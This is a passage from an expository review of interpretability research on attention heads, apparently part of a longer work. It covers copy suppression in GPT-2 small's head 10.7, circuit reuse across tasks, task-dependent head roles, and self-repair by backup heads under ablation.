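|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about "John" to the token after its first mention |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 4 | Signal the same repetition, using what the previous token heads copied |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At the end of the sentence, turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
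| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Raise the logit of "Mary" if someone removes the name movers |

The negative name movers are heads 10.7 and 11.10. Wang and colleagues found them by replacing each head's direct contribution to the logits with its contribution on a sentence with three unrelated names. This greatly reduced the logit difference for name movers but greatly increased it for 10.7 and 11.10. In a test on the circuit alone, removing 10.7 when 11.10 was already removed raised the average logit difference from 3.13 to 4.07.

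So 10.7 looked harmful. On Cummins's definition it is hard to give it any function in this task, because a head that works against "Mary" doesn't help explain how the model arrives at "Mary". Wang and colleagues speculated that the negative heads help the model hedge, since training penalizes confident wrong answers heavily. The head's effect was evidently not limited to names, because they also noticed that the same heads lowered the score of the correct next token when the model read 100 random tokens twice in a row.

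### The same head on ordinary text

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, examined 10.7 on OpenWebText, a public imitation of the web pages that GPT-2 learned from. They proposed that its main role is the same everywhere, and called it copy suppression:

1. Earlier layers predict that the next token will be one that has already appeared in the text.
2. The head attends to the earlier appearance of that token.
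3. The head lowers the token's logit.

Their standard example is "All's fair in love and". *All's Fair in Love and Love*, a post about the project by McDougall, Conmy and Rushing, reports that the model continues with a second "love" instead of "war" when head 10.7 is ablated.

To see how common this is, McDougall and colleagues sampled from the 5% of predictions that removing the head harmed most, which account for half of the head's benefit to the model. In 80% of the sample, a token from the text was among the model's top ten predictions just before the head acted, among the two tokens the head attended to most, and among the ten whose logits it lowered most. The sample contains only cases where the head was useful, so it can't show what the head does the rest of the time.

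### The rule in the head's weights

Two fixed matrices determine what a head does. W_QK determines where it attends by matching a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position. W_OV determines what it writes after attending there.

Let u_s be the vector that the model compares with the residual stream to get the logit of token s. If the stream at some position points strongly along u_s, the model is predicting s at that point. Let e_t be the vector that represents token t after the model's first neuron layer. Then, leaving out some rescaling,

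attention score for t when the model predicts s = u_s · W_QK · e_t

change in the logit of s when the head attends to t = u_s · W_OV · e_t

If the head suppresses copies, the first number should be unusually high and the second unusually low when s and t are the same token. McDougall and colleagues calculated both for every pair in the model's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. For 95.72% of tokens, predicting the token produced the highest attention score for that same token. For 84.70%, attending to the token made its logit one of the ten that fell most. Many of the exceptions were words like "of" and "the".

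A head that only attended to repeats of the current word might also pass the attention test, because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed input words and to score candidates for the next word. McDougall and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with e_s in place of u_s, as if the query held the current word instead of the predicted next word, and found a much weaker match.

The output weights of 10.7 predicted its effect on real text well. When the head gave a token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten it lowered most in 78.24% of cases. Output weights were less reliable for many autoencoder features, probably because 10.7 is near the end of the model and most of its effect on prediction error reaches the logits directly. When the attended token was in the top ten but not first, the token lowered most was usually closely related to it. For example, attending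 to "prisons" lowered "prison".

### Removing everything except copy suppression

The weights show what the head can do, but not how much of its effect on ordinary text is copy suppression. To measure that, McDougall and colleagues designed an ablation that leaves only copy suppression in place:

1. At each position, they kept what the head brought from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point, and replaced the rest with averages.
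2. From what remained, they kept only the part that directly lowers the logit of the attended token.
3. They measured how far the model's next-token probabilities had moved from normal.

They then compared the result with replacing the head's whole direct contribution with its average:

share explained = 1 − D(copy suppression only) / D(average)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, averaged over the text. The formula has the same form as the ablation score for GPT-4's neuron labels. The share explained was 76.9% with both restrictions, 95.2% with only the first, and 81.1% with only the second. For the 1% of predictions that the head affects most, the share explained with both restrictions was 88.1%.

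This is a much more demanding test than checking whether a label fits the texts that activate a head most strongly. The 76.9% result shows that most of the head's effect passes through copy suppression. But because the ablation keeps the head's real attention to the surviving tokens, the result doesn't show that anyone could predict from the rule how strongly the head will act on a new sentence. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain exactly when the head acts or how much.

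A wrong theory also would not necessarily score zero on this scale. The same restrictions preserved more than half of the effect of many other late heads, though none scored as high as head 10.7. The share explained depends on how the effect is measured. Copy suppression accounted for 82% of head 10.7's net effect on prediction error, but only 45% when increases and decreases in error could not cancel.

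### What the remainder may be

The largest known gap in this explanation concerns the query. If the head attends to a token t because the model predicts it, the part of the residual stream along u_t should be enough to reproduce its attention to t. McDougall and colleagues recalculated the attention using only that part, and the share explained was just 25%. Allowing for related word forms and fitting a separate scale and offset for every token raised that share to 61%.

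Something else in the residual stream therefore affects where 10.7 attends. In the Mary and John task, it comes from the name movers, which also supply the prediction, but nobody has identified what it is. McDougall and colleagues write in the post that they had long believed the prediction was the main input, because all their earlier experiments had suggested this. The weight calculation used artificial queries that contained only a prediction, so it could show that a prediction is enough to attract the head's attention, but not that real queries work that way.

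The paper's evidence suggests that the remainder is more likely to be copy suppression that the test failed to capture than a different job, although the paper says that the head "has other important functions". The improved version of the query test went badly wrong on 57 of 6,000 predictions, and in 39 of those the head was attending mostly to a capitalised word. Names and other proper nouns are words that one would expect a model to copy too readily. McDougall and colleagues also found few cases in which the head's attention depended on the unidentified part of the query and not on the prediction.

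Some of the gap on the output side probably has a similar explanation. The second restriction keeps only the suppression of the attended token itself. When the head attends to "prisons" and lowers the prediction of "prison", the test discards much of that effect, even though it is copy suppression in any ordinary sense.

### When suppressing a copy helps

Lowering the logit of a wrong word raises the probability of every other word, including the right one. Suppose that earlier layers give a copied word a probability of p, that it turns out to be correct in a fraction f of such cases, and that the head lowers its logit by δ. The average gain in the log-probability of the correct word is

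gain = −f · δ − ln(1 − p + p · e^(−δ))

For small δ this is approximately (p − f) · δ, so suppression helps only when earlier layers assign too high a probability to copies. For example, with p = 0.6 and δ = 1, suppression helps if the copy is correct less than about 48% of the time.

In Wang and colleagues' task, the name that the name movers copy is the correct answer in almost every sentence, so f is close to 1 and suppression almost always does harm. Ordinary text contains many places where the model would tend to copy a word incorrectly, and 10.7 lowers the model's error on average in those places. Even so, McDougall and colleagues found that 10.7 makes the prediction worse almost as often as it makes it better. The original observation that 10.7 works against "Mary" was therefore correct, but it would have been a mistake to assume that a task in which copying is almost always right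 is typical.

The rule also accounts for the result on repeated random tokens. Researchers had previously described "anti-induction" heads, which lower the score of "Obama" when "Barack" appears again after an earlier "Barack Obama". In GPT-2 small, 10.7 ranks first among all heads both on a measure of this behaviour and on how much it suppresses the correct name in Wang and colleagues' task, and the same rule explains both. If someone removes the name movers, the head has less to suppress and stops lowering the score of "Mary", which is one of the ways the model repairs itself.

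"Copy suppression" is a much more general description than "negative name mover", but it is still contextual in Craver's terms, with the whole model as the context instead of one task. It refers to what earlier layers predict and what happens to the logits. The weights alone show only that when a query resembles u_t and a key resembles e_t, the head writes roughly the opposite of u_t. The direction u_t amounts to a prediction of t because the model's final matrix converts it into one. With a different final matrix, the same head might suppress nothing, just as the unit h2 had a different effect in each of the three toy networks.

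### True statements and false ones

A separate study, *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024), described the same head more favourably, as one of a few that push GPT-2 small towards the truth. The study used 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". In 96% of them, the model scored the false answer from the prompt above the true one. The few heads that pushed towards the truth did so mainly by lowering the false word's score, and multiplying their attention to that word produced many more true answers.

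*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on the two heads responsible, 10.7 and 11.10. Multiplying the heads' attention to the false word by five raised the number of true answers from 412 to 5,032 out of 10,000. This result alone could suggest that the heads help the model recall facts or reject falsehoods.

The two explanations predict different results when the prompt states the truth. If the heads pick out falsehoods, they should give little attention to a true statement, so multiplying that attention by five or ten would change little. If they suppress copying, they should attend to the true word and lower its score. When Campregher and colleagues replaced the false words with true ones, the model's share of true answers fell below 90% with fivefold attention and below 70% with tenfold attention, which favours copy suppression.

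The original gain also depended less on recall than it seemed to. With attention increased tenfold, the model gave the true answer in 71% of prompts whose subject already contained it, as "Apple Watch" contains "Apple", but in only 23% of the others. Lowering the false word's score mostly let the model copy a different word from the prompt.

Multiplying attention by ten takes a head far outside its normal range, so these experiments show what head 10.7 does under that intervention more clearly than what it contributes normally. Without any intervention, the head's effect varied considerably with the type of answer, such as a language or a place. The copy suppression rule predicts the direction of the effect but not this variation.

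### Similar heads in other models

Two studies of GPT-2 small's weights broadly agree with this account. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) classified 10.7 and 11.10 as suppressing the copying of names. It did so without task prompts, but copy suppression is broader because it isn't limited to names. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, found an unusually large overlap between the directions that 10.7 writes to and those that 11.10 uses for its queries, as one would expect if 11.10 responds to predictions that 10.7 has already reduced.

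McDougall and colleagues found weaker copy suppression in the Pythia models, a family of open language models, and found no head in a larger model that fits the rule as cleanly as 10.7. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports that a comparable head in GPT-2 medium lowers the score of the repeated name in the Mary and John task, which helps the model answer correctly. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes a suppressing head in a tiny network that sorts numbers. Removing the head slightly raised the network's error but didn't change its accuracy. This head runs in parallel with the copying head, so it can't be responding to that head's prediction, and "copy suppression" refers to a different mechanism there.

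Nobody knows why training produces such heads. McDougall and colleagues suggest that the heads reduce overconfidence, correct crude copying learned earlier, or offset a side effect of using the same matrix to encode input words and score output words. The last suggestion can't explain the Pythia heads, because Pythia uses separate matrices.

*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) tracked Pythia models' performance on the Mary and John task during training. Early on, the 160-million-parameter model usually chose the repeated name, which is wrong, and was correct only 31.7% of the time, even as its general prediction error kept falling. Heads that copied the repeated name partly caused these errors. The head that later suppressed the name gave it less than 1% of its attention at this stage. As the model recovered, that attention and the head's suppressing effect grew. Putting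 the head's fully trained weights into early versions of the models produced 35% to 68% of the eventual improvement, depending on model size.

This order of events fits the idea that suppression develops to correct crude copying. But it is only weak evidence against the overconfidence theory, because a head can't learn to suppress copied predictions until other heads are making them.

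## The same attention heads under different tasks

Head 10.7 follows roughly the same rule in the Mary and John sentences as on ordinary web pages. Researchers have compared the circuits a model uses for different tasks to find out whether other heads also keep their roles. In a more controlled experiment, they changed the question in a prompt but kept the facts the same.

### Names and colours

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, by Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick, compared the Mary and John task in GPT-2 medium with a second task. In the second task, the prompt lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. The model always answered with one of the three colours, but it was right only 49.6% of the time, while guessing among the three would be right 33% of the time.

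Both tasks require the model to copy one of several words from the prompt, and GPT-2 medium does this in similar ways. Some heads detect a repeated word ("John" or "pencil"), and mover heads later copy a name or a colour into the answer. Between these steps, the names task uses inhibition heads, which turn the movers' attention away from "John", while the colour task uses "content gatherer" heads, which collect information about which object the question mentions and direct the movers towards its colour. When Merullo and colleagues stopped the content gatherers from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, which is close to guessing. Doing the same to random heads in those layers had no effect.

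Of the 32 heads in the two circuits, 25 (78%) belong to both. The other seven are three content gatherers that matter only in the colour task, and three inhibition heads and a negative mover, which lowers the score of whatever it attends to, that matter only in the name task.

The inhibition heads were still active in the colour task. They attended to the listed colours without favouring the wrong ones, and replacing their activity with activity from another prompt slightly improved the answers. Merullo and colleagues then forced all four names-only heads to split their attention equally between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes.

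The experimenters had to know the right answer to pick out the wrong colours, so the higher accuracy isn't surprising in itself. The negative mover lowers the wrong colours' scores directly, and forcing only its attention brought accuracy to 78.1%. The inhibition heads are more informative because they work mainly through other heads. Forcing only their attention brought accuracy to 81.5%, and the movers attended less to the wrong colours and favoured the right one about three times as strongly, as expected from the names circuit. An inhibition head therefore affects the movers in the same way in both tasks if it attends to the right words, but in the colour task its normal inputs don't indicate which words those are.

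### What overlap between circuits shows

A head could belong to two circuits because the tasks share a method, or because the model needs that head for almost everything. Li and Subramani (2026) tried to separate these possibilities in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using five models and six tasks, including the names task, addition and science questions. They found a circuit of attention heads and whole neuron layers for each task, then measured how much ablating each circuit damaged performance on every task.

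With one standard method of finding circuits, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. With a second method, the difference was 5.4 points. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more task-specific, with differences of 29.4 and 26.8 points, but few of the neurons recurred across examples of the same task.

The 78% overlap is therefore weak evidence that the two tasks share a method. The objection is weaker against the rest of Merullo and colleagues' evidence, because they also tested whether the inhibition heads would affect the mover heads in a particular way. Merullo and colleagues' circuits also contain only attention heads, whereas most of the overlap that Li and Subramani examined closely came from neuron layers. In Llama 3.2 3B, only three of the 17 components shared by all six circuits were heads,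 and one of those three attended mostly to the start-of-text marker.

A lack of overlap between circuits can also be misleading. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept one copying task and varied only how common the copied tokens were in the training data. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. Rare and common tokens gave different circuits, but connections found only in the circuit for rare tokens, for example, also helped with common ones. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of their performance. Repeating the search with the same kind of token also produced different circuits, so some of the differences came from the search.

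The choice of search method can affect which circuit is found more than the choice of task does. The circuits that Li and Subramani's two methods found for the same task overlapped by 0.23, on a scale where 1 means identical, while one method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

### One set of facts, two questions

Comparing names with colours changes almost everything in the prompt. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, changed only the question. Each prompt states whether three arrows between invented names are present: A → B, B → C and A → C. One question asks whether the first two are both present, forming a path from A to C through B. The other asks whether the direct arrow, A → C, is present. To compare the heads' behaviour, they used graphs for which the two questions have opposite answers.

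They studied five models with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. In each, they chose three heads, called H1, H2 and H3 in order of depth, and one later point in the residual stream. At each of these sites they found a direction along which activity differs between the two questions. They then defined two measures, both taken at the last position in the prompt:

influence of i on j = (zⱼ⁺ − zⱼ⁻) / 4

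importance of i = m − m(i replaced)

To measure influence, they push head i's output two standard deviations one way along its direction, then two the other way. The values zⱼ⁺ and zⱼ⁻ are the resulting positions of the later site j along its own direction, also in standard deviations. Influence is the effect on j per unit of push, and it includes indirect effects because everything between i and j runs as usual. To measure importance, they replace i's activity with its average and see how much m, the logit of the right answer minus that of the wrong one, falls. Both are downstream effects, like Δ(x) in the toy networks.

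In Falcon-H1-1.5B, the smallest of the five models, H1's influence changed as follows:

| H1's influence on | Path question | Direct-arrow question |
|---|---|---|
| H2 | −0.0145 | 0.0010 |
| H3 | 0.0107 | 0.0238 |
| Later residual stream | 0.0446 | 0.0346 |

Changing the question more than doubled H1's influence on H3 and almost eliminated its influence on H2. All of these effects are small, though. Pushing H1 by one standard deviation moves H3 by about one or two hundredths of a standard deviation. In the other four models, the largest changes involved H2. For the direct-arrow question, H2 had more influence on H3 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and less influence on the later residual stream in Qwen3-14B and the larger Falcon model.

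Mohapatra and Bassett also report that the pattern of influence changed more between questions than the pattern of importance did, but this result depends on including the residual-stream site. They treated each set of values as a vector and measured the angle between the vectors for the two questions. In Gemma, the angle was 30 degrees larger for influence than for importance. The residual-stream site was much more important than any head and accounted for at least 97.8% of the importance vector's squared length, so the heads had almost no effect on the angle for importance. When that site was left out, influence changed more in two models and importance in the other two, and none of the differences was statistically reliable.

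### Changing the question from inside

In a second experiment, Mohapatra and Bassett kept the written question fixed as well. They numbered the three facts and asked whether the arrow in fact 1, or in fact 2, was present. Gemma and Qwen answered all of these prompts correctly. The experiment then went as follows:

1. On reference prompts, they recorded the residual stream before layer 12, from the fact number in the question onwards, and calculated the average difference between the two questions. They used only graphs in which both questions have the same answer, so that the difference would not simply encode an answer.
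2. They added this difference to the residual stream while the model was reading a question about fact 1.
3. They measured how much the outputs of H2 and H3 changed when each fact switched between absent and present.

The edit worked in both directions. On all 512 prompts where the two questions have opposite answers, each model switched to the other question's answer. On the 512 prompts where the answers agree, each model kept the right answer. Random edits of the same size changed none of the answers.

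To describe which fact a head responds to, Mohapatra and Bassett calculated each fact's share of the head's total response:

share of fact f = E_f / (E₁ + E₂ + E₃)

where E_f is the average squared change in the head's output when fact f changes. In Gemma, fact 2's share at H2 rose from about 7% to about 86%, although the text still asked about fact 1.

| Rise in fact 2's share, in percentage points | H2 | H3 |
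|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 78.9 | 97.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 68.7 | 91.8 |

These are changes in tuning. H2 and H3 are in layer 24 or later, well after the edit, so they applied the same weights to different inputs. An inverter in front of the XOR network had the same kind of effect on h2.

The experiment doesn't rule out that the heads' role stayed the same. Mohapatra and Bassett selected H2 and H3 partly because their activity differed between prompts with the answer "true" and prompts with the answer "false". A head that passes on the answer to any question would respond to fact 1 when the model is answering about fact 1, and to fact 2 when it is answering about fact 2. "Carries the answer" would then be a better label for it than "responds to fact 1", because it would apply under both questions. Heads that weren't selected also switched. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means that a head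 has moved completely from one fact to the other, the median head in the last third of the layers after the edit scored 0.93 in Gemma and 0.85 in Qwen.

H2 and H3 also each contributed little to the switched answer. Mohapatra and Bassett restored the unedited output of one head at a time, leaving the edit in place elsewhere, and this reversed between 0.6% and 1.6% of the shift in the answer. A head's response can therefore follow the question almost perfectly even when the answer hardly depends on that head alone.

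### Predicting one head from another

If H2's effect on H3 depends on which question the model is answering, then measurements made in one state should predict poorly in the other. Mohapatra and Bassett tested this with what they call a response map. They nudged H2 along two directions, recorded the changes in H3, and combined them into a matrix:

M = ½ · Σ bₖaₖᵀ / ‖aₖ‖²

Here aₖ is the change in H2's output along direction k, and bₖ is the resulting change in H3's output. Multiplying M by any other change in H2's output predicts the resulting change in H3's. For every prompt, they made one map with the edit and one without it. They then replaced H2's output with its output on a prompt in which one fact was different, and compared the predicted change in H3's output with the actual change.

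The map from the matching state had a mean squared error 53.6% lower than the average of the two maps in Gemma, and 5.0% lower in Qwen. The errors look different against the simplest possible prediction, that H3 won't change:

| Error as a share of the error from predicting no change | Matching map | Average of both maps |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 18% | 39% |
| Qwen3-14B | 81% | 85% |

In Gemma, knowing the state improved the prediction from mediocre to good. In Qwen, both maps missed most of what happened, so the state accounted for only a small part of what was missing. Each map also came from the same prompt it was predicting. Mohapatra and Bassett leave open whether a map would work on a new graph or question, as it would have to in order to predict an intervention in advance.

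The most direct evidence that the rest of the network changes how it uses a head comes from a test on versions of Gemma and Qwen that Mohapatra and Bassett had trained on graph questions. The task was to determine whether two arrows were both present. The first arrow was always absent, but they added to H2 the signal that normally accompanies its presence. The first arrow affected the answer only when the second was present; otherwise the answer was "false". The added signal was identical in both cases, but H3's average squared response was 1.40 times as large in Gemma, and 1.53 times in Qwen, when the first arrow mattered. In Gemma, however, after Mohapatra and Bassett subtracted the effect of scrambled signals, the difference remained for only one of the two arrows they tested and was slightly reversed for the other.

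All of these influence measurements concern a few selected heads and a synthetic task with three yes-or-no facts. In ordinary text, it is rarely so clear which facts matter to a question.

### Labels from narrow tests

A head can seem specific to one kind of question because researchers searched for it using only that kind. If a prompt states that the capital of Japan is Tokyo and then asks for the capital of China, a model becomes more likely to answer "Tokyo". In 2025, Niu and colleagues found heads whose ablation reduces this error, and concluded that these heads largely differ between relations, such as capitals or colours. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, repeated the search for each of 19 relations in Llama 3.1 8B, selecting 80 of the model's 1,024 heads each time. They also ran one search on a mixture of relations.

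On average, the set of 80 heads from the mixed search shared about 33 heads with each relation-specific set, compared with about 6 expected by chance. Of the 80 heads, 75 appeared in at least one relation-specific set, but this is weaker evidence because 19 random sets of 80 would be expected to include about 63 of them. Ablating the mixed set also counteracted the distracting sentence about as well as ablating the set found for the relation in question (1.46 against 1.40, where 1 means exactly undoing the harm).

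A set of heads found with one relation still worked best on that relation, and slightly better on related ones than on unrelated ones. But someone who had tested only capitals could easily have labelled a general copying head as a "capital city" head.

Some heads keep the same general role across tasks while the content of their output changes. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for heads whose output names the task when projected onto the vocabulary. In Llama 3.1 8B, head 25 of layer 16 promotes words like "cities" when the prompt asks for a capital, and words like "companies" when it asks who makes a product. In both tasks the head names the kind of answer wanted, so "city head" would be too narrow a description. On average, 73% of the heads that named a task given as an instruction also named the same task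 given as a list of examples.

Yang and colleagues checked the label with activation patching. They took these heads' average activity on prompts that specified a task, amplified it, and inserted it into a prompt without one, such as "Japan:". Activity from instructions and from examples improved the answers by similar amounts, but activity from the same heads on a related task did not. Their definition is loose, since a head qualifies if just one of its top ten words fits the task in a tenth of the prompts. However, the patching results don't depend on the words alone.

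A label can also be too general to be of much use. *S3martCirc* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2027) divides the components of any circuit into those that transform information and those that mostly pass it on. It finds both kinds in the names circuit and in a circuit for completing acronyms. Name movers and negative name movers both count as transforming, although they push the answer in opposite directions. The paper calls the two categories roles, but they describe components in isolation, because they are based only on comparing a component's input with its output.

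### Labels that change within a single answer

"Retrieval heads" copy information from a long text into the answer. Researchers usually identify them by averaging over many texts and then treat the list as fixed. Lin, Li and colleagues (*Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, 2026) instead checked every head at every token the model produced. They counted a head as retrieving if the token it attended to most was in the relevant passage and was also the token the model produced next.

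In Llama 3.1 8B, about 13 heads met this definition at a time, but 238 met it at least once. The overlap between the heads retrieving at a given moment and the usual top 20 was only 0.35, and it ranged from 0.18 to 0.46 across five models. The overlap is low partly because the sets differ in size. Even if all 13 active heads were among the top 20, it would be 0.65.

Lin and colleagues also disabled the heads that were retrieving at each moment, which damaged the model's answers far more than disabling the same number of heads from the fixed list. We should expect some of that difference, since the definition picks out heads that are attending to the word the model is about to produce. Still, the fixed list is a poor guide to which heads matter for a particular word. This doesn't show that the heads' roles change from word to word, because a head may have the role of copying a certain kind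 of information but perform it only when that information is needed. Similarly, h2 had a role in the XOR network but was idle on three of its four inputs.

A claim about a head's role can also pass several tests on one prompt and fail on the next. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) studied heads that Qwen2.5-7B needs to add and subtract clock times. Ablating five of them damaged this task much more than other tasks, and restoring the leading head's normal activity while the model read the prompt undid 82% of the damage from ablating that head. One possible interpretation is that the head signals which operation to perform.

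To test this, Quirke patched the head's activity from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.21. But a control patch between prompts with the same operation raised the corresponding score by 1.34, so the effect wasn't specific to addition. The head seems to carry general information about the prompt. The ablation and the repair had shown that the head mattered for clock arithmetic, but they hadn't established why.

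### Fixed weights and changing signals

An attention head uses the same matrices, W_QK and W_OV, for every task. A new task can change only the contents of the residual stream that the head reads and what later components do with the head's output. By contrast, the membrane properties of some neurons in the crab's stomach can change when those neurons switch circuits.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced these inputs directly in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. For each head that mattered in the Mary and John task, they identified which earlier components produced the signals that determined where it attended. The circuits fell into distinct groups, and the same heads received systematically different signals in different groups. In GPT-2 the grouping depended on the order of the names, while in Pythia it depended on smaller changes in wording. When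 Franco and colleagues gave models the task in four languages, the models reused many components, but the signals between those components were often language-specific.

The later components can change what a head does to the answer even if the head's own output stays the same. The toy network needs only one more unit to show this. Suppose that a signal g is 1 when the question is "are both inputs on?" and 0 for any other question, and that a later unit computes

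r = max(0, h2 + g − 1)

When g is 1, r equals h2. When g is 0, r is 0 regardless of h2, because h2 never exceeds 1. So h2 controls r under one question and has no effect on it under the other, although the weights are the same. In the original networks, changing h2's role required rewriting the readout, but here it only requires changing the prompt. Ablating h2 while g is 0 would wrongly suggest that h2 never affects r.

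Only experiments can show how often real heads are in this position. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) describes work in which the names circuit carried over to reworded prompts but gained extra connections, and cautions against assuming either that a circuit will carry over to a new setting or that it won't. To use a head's label on a new task, a researcher therefore has to check on that task whether the head still receives the signals its label implies, and whether intervening on it still has the same effect on the components that read its output.

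## Backup heads and dormant pathways

The evidence for most of the roles described so far comes from interventions, which can mislead in two opposite ways. Ablating a component can understate its contribution, because later components may change their output in response. Patching a well-chosen part of a component's activity can overstate its contribution, because the patch may change the answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

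Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small's name-copying circuit compensates for the loss of some of its heads. When they removed the three heads that copy "Mary" into the answer, the logit difference between "Mary" and the other name fell by only 5%, because other heads had begun to copy "Mary". Wang and colleagues named the eight most influential of these "backup name movers".

### Direct and total effects

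*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes such cases with two terms from the study of causation. The direct effect of ablating a component is the change in the output when every other component keeps its normal value. The total effect is the change in the output when all later components recompute their values after the ablation, which is what Δ(x) measured in the toy networks.

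Suppose that a head adds 3 logits to the right word. The direct effect of ablating it is −3. If later components respond by giving back 2 logits, the total effect is only −1. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference:

self-repair = total effect − direct effect = −1 − (−3) = 2

Those 2 logits can come from a backup head that starts working or from a suppressing component that stops:

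| Contribution to the right word's logit | Head | Later component | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup, intact model | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Backup, head ablated | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Suppression, intact model | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Suppression, head ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ablation shows a loss of 1 logit in both cases. This is a reasonable estimate of the head's net contribution under suppression, where the later component was already cancelling most of the head's effect, but it is misleading when there is a backup, because the head was supplying all 3 logits. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher has to measure the later components before and after the ablation.

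A monkey's brain compensated for a silenced area over several hours, partly because the animal kept practising. A language model's weights stay fixed, so it compensates within a single run, and the total effect of silencing a component already includes that compensation.

### How much models repair

McGrath and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though later layers also lost an input they may have needed.

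Ablating attention layer 18 on one prompt led attention layer 20 to increase its contribution. Neuron layers that had been lowering the answer's score also lowered it less. In the middle of the model, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logits. The relationship was strongest at layer 23 of 32, where compensation accounted for 92% of the variance in how later layers' direct effects changed. Almost all the compensation there came from neuron layers suppressing the answer less, so little of it was backup in the sense of another component taking over.

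Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads instead of whole layers, and used general text instead of factual prompts. They found self-repair in several families of models, mainly in the later layers. It was incomplete on average and varied widely between tokens. Removing a head triggered almost no compensation on some tokens, while on others the model overcorrected and predicted the next token better without the head. Some heads with large direct effects showed no clear relationship between direct and total effect. Researchers therefore can't correct for self-repair by multiplying an ablation result by a standard factor.

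Rushing and Nanda think that searches for circuits will still find most of the important heads. A few components matter far more than the rest, so their effects usually stand out even when badly reduced. Components near the cut-off are more likely to be wrongly included or excluded.

### Where the repair comes from

Some self-repair involves no component reacting to the loss. Before a model scores the next token, it applies layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a number S proportional to the stream's length as a vector. Removing a head often shortens that vector. The model then divides by a smaller number, S′, which enlarges everything that remains:

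change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · original logit + (S/S′) · direct effect

If the correct word's logit is 15, the head's direct effect is −3 and S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 3.06 = −2.76. Rescaling alone recovers 0.24 of the 3 logits.

The size of this effect depends on the type of ablation. Rushing and Nanda tested one head in a small Pythia model on the tokens where it had its largest direct effects. Replacing the head's output with its output on other text reduced the layer normalisation divisor on about 91% of these tokens, and setting the output to zero reduced it on all of them. They estimate that layer normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. They treat this figure as rough, and elsewhere describe it as a share of the self-repair, which would normally be a smaller amount.

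Individual neurons can also do a lot of the repair. On over 40% of the tokens where one head in Llama-7B mattered most, the most responsive of the last layer's 11,008 neurons made up for 10% of the head's direct effect. Many such neurons had been suppressing the right word and suppressed it less when the head was removed. They differed from prompt to prompt, so nobody could list a model's "repair neurons" in advance.

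In the names task, McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers and measured how much each later head's contribution changed. The copy-suppressing heads, 10.7 and 11.10, which have less to suppress without the name movers, accounted for 39% of the total change. The 39% covers attention heads in one task, so one can't add it to the 30% for layer normalisation.

The backup heads respond in the opposite way. They attend less to a name when a name mover copies it, and when the name mover is removed, they attend to the name more and copy it. McDougall and colleagues tested whether the prediction of "Mary" causes the reduced attention. Removing that prediction from the name movers' output changed most backup heads very little, so they must be responding mainly to something else.

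Nobody has established why self-repair occurs. Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. Chinchilla was trained without dropout and still showed self-repair, so dropout can't be necessary, though it may have contributed in GPT-2.

### Does an idle backup head have a role?

On Cummins's account, the answer depends on which capacity is being explained. A head that contributes nothing in the intact model doesn't help explain how that model answers "Mary", but the backup heads are an important part of explaining how the model can still answer "Mary" without the name movers. No model undergoes ablation in ordinary use, as McGrath and colleagues point out, so this second capacity matters only in a laboratory. Cummins's example of the left kidney differs from a dormant backup head because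 the kidney is never idle.

Rushing and Nanda report that, on other text, the backup heads sometimes copy names even when no head has been ablated. The backup heads therefore seem to have the role of copying names but not to perform it on every input, which is the distinction Barack drew for brain regions. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backup heads began to copy names too. This suggests that both groups respond to the same signal and that the name movers, which mostly come earlier in the model, usually respond to it first.

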